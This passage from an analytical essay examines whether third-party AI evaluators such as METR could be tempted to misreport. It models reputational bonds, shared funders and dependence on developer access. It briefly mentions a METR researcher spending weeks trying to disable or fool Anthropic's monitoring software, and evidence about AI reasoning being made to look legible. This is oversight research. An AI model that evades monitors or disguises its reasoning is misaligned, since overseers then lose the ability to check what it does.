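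METR's most important findings now rest largely on confidential evidence. For its spring 2026 assessment of four developers, it used incidents the companies had reported privately and their statements that they had not intentionally trained AI reasoning to look legible. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the company's monitoring software. However, METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

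METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but can't examine it.

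Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't help readers judge whether METR got the answer right.

Even someone who saw the hidden evidence might be unable to prove misreporting, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to object if the estimate was too high. The report came out while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome the news that its research had doubled in speed. A developer with access to the data will usually rebut an invented danger, but it may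 not if the danger also makes the company more attractive to investors.

Part of the estimate will become easier to check. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had earlier reported because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Once those models are on sale, outsiders can test them, but they still won't be able to check how much of the improvement came from AI, which is the part that matters most for future risk.

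Evaluators with less access than METR may be harder to catch when they leave something out. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and evaluators on the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. If no unwelcome result appeared, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had left one out, Anthropic had blocked one, or nobody had found one.

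A p of 0.5 seems possible for a surprising result on a public model, and 0.05 for one that rests on confidential records. With f at 0.25, METR's bond would be $2 million for the first and $200,000 for the second. Deeper access has given METR more to report and made it less likely that anyone would catch a false report.

### The bond beside a delay or a disaster

The table compares the bonds from the start of the section with the $270 million estimate for a two-week delay and with California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage.

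| Evaluator | Middle bond, share of delay cost | High bond, share of delay cost | Middle bond, share of $1 billion | High bond, share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 0.6% | 4% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| Apollo Research | 1.0% | 5.6% | 0.26% | 1.5% |
| Irregular | 0.3% | 14% | 0.08% | 3.7% |
| LMArena | 5.6% | 57% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Faculty (Accenture) | 5.7% | 84% | 1.5% | 23% |
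| AISI's director | 0.05% | Same | 0.01% | Same |
| CAISI's director | 0.01% | Same | 0.002% | Same |

The shares in the last two columns would be about one and a half times as large if they were measured against California's other threshold, 50 deaths, valued at about $650 million.

Even in the high case, no bond matches the cost of a two-week delay. METR's middle bond of $1.6 million is about a 170th of that cost, so a developer willing to risk a scandal could easily afford to offer METR more than the bond. That doesn't mean $1.6 million would buy a false report, since future access is likelier to tempt METR than a bribe, and a bribe could cause a scandal costlier than the delay.

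The comparison with $1 billion matters for compensating victims of a disaster, who couldn't recover much from METR, which had net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024. To deter a false report, a bond needs only to be as large as the expected harm that the report adds, not as large as the disaster. In the earlier example, hiding a danger added $5 million to the expected harm if an honest report had an even chance of stopping the release, and $200,000 if that chance was one in 50. METR's $1.6 million is about a third of the first figure and eight times the second. A bond that is a tiny share of the legal threshold can therefore be adequate for a report that few decisions depend on, though it would be far too small for one that could prevent a pandemic.

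### Trouble that would reach several evaluators at once

The calculations so far treat each evaluator's funding risk as separate from the others'. But METR and Epoch share at least two supporters, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. Coefficient Giving helped start Apollo and supplies nearly all of Epoch's listed donations. The European AI Office hires both METR and Epoch.

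METR does have supporters outside this circle. RAND (2024) lists the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation among the members of the Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large award. The announcement doesn't list which members funded the award, and one award doesn't make them regular donors.

Evaluators also work together. Epoch lists METR among its collaborators and clients, and worked on a software engineering benchmark for it in 2025. The two also produced MirrorCode, a test in which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. This cooperation is useful, but it gives some of the people best able to find a flaw in METR's work a reason to raise it privately, which makes readers less likely to hear about it.

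A fall in AI share prices would hurt many evaluators at the same time. Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares, Epoch owns AI shares, and investors in Apollo, Irregular and LMArena are also exposed to the AI industry. If such a crash had a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cost METR half its donations, it would add roughly 5 percentage points to h, lowering METR's middle franchise value from $16 million to $12 million and its bond from $1.6 million to $1.2 million.

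The greater danger would come once the crash had begun. If METR's leaders thought its income had an 80 percent chance of ending within a year, the bond would fall to about $280,000, close to Klein and Leffler's case of a seller nearing its last sale. Developers short of money might be most desperate to release a model then. But if developers stopped hiring, evaluators' staff would have worse jobs to go to, so k would rise and staff would have more reason to protect their current jobs.

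Access depends on even fewer parties than money does. METR's assessments cover mainly Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of shutting METR out for reasons unrelated to accuracy, METR would face a 19 percent chance each year of losing access to at least one of them. METR could lose access after a theft of confidential data, or through a government order like the reported request that kept new American models from AISI. That request affected two developers at once. The pseudonymous newsletter writer SE Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports, but nobody has announced a guarantee that METR will keep its access.

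### Would committed staff be honest anyway?

People who work for these charities might reasonably consider these calculations irrelevant. Many took the job because they fear what AI could do, and they would see no sense in hiding a danger to protect a grant.

The formula can accommodate them. Let m be the amount of money it would take to persuade the people in charge to publish something they know to be false. Honesty then pays if

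p · f · V + m ≥ g + a

Suppose one developer accounts for a quarter of METR's $16 million franchise value and has a one-in-four chance of leaving after an unwelcome report. The expected cost of publishing, a, is then $1 million. If the report rests on confidential records, the bond is only $200,000, so even with nothing to gain from lying, METR needs an m of at least $800,000 to make honesty worthwhile. That is $20,000 for each of 40 employees, while the invented METR researcher who turned down a developer's shares was giving up $200,000 every year. For findings that outsiders can't check, conscience could therefore easily be a stronger protection than the bond.

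But readers can't observe m. McLennan and Park's *The Market for Liars* models auditors with identical technology, some of whom start with a reputation for honesty. Under certain conditions, those auditors refuse bribes because they fear losing that reputation. To outsiders, this looks the same as refusing out of conscience, because the two kinds of auditor would act differently only when nobody could catch them.

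METR's staff may also change. Its advertised salaries now reach $503,000, according to Business Standard, and may attract some people who care less about the mission than the founders did. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, Barnes described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Commitment also doesn't prevent honest bias, such as accepting a frightening result too quickly. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes a cruder version of this argument, citing METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The article is openly partisan and identifies no distorted finding. METR's social ties could also give it a reason to go easy on developers. SE Gyges notes that METR has disclosed that some of its staff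 have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

METR's published results don't fit a simple bias toward alarm. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) covers a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, a result that sceptics of AI progress gladly quoted. In its November 2026 work at Anthropic, METR gave very little weight to the most dramatic evidence available, informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, though it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

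METR's researchers also seem to have expected less than they found. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it hard to explain an estimate of two times as researchers finding what they expected. The low prediction is weaker evidence against a more general tendency toward worrying conclusions, because the redacted material could be read in more than one way.

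Donors could correct that kind of bias only if they didn't share it. Foundations that fund AI safety mostly believe that the risks are serious, and might forgive an exaggerated warning as an error in the right direction. Suppose such donors would cut METR's franchise value by only 5 percent after a false alarm. Even if a developer's rebuttal made exposure 80 percent likely, METR's expected loss would be $640,000, less than half its middle bond, plus whatever the angry developer withdrew. If the alarm also raised $1 million in new donations, a tenth of it surplus, METR would gain $100,000. That is less than the expected loss, so METR would still have some financial reason to avoid false alarms, but much less reason to spend another month looking for a flaw in a result that everyone involved already believes.

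Donors could pay for that month. They could also pay a sceptic to examine the same confidential evidence and publish a separate interpretation, if the developer agreed to give the sceptic access.
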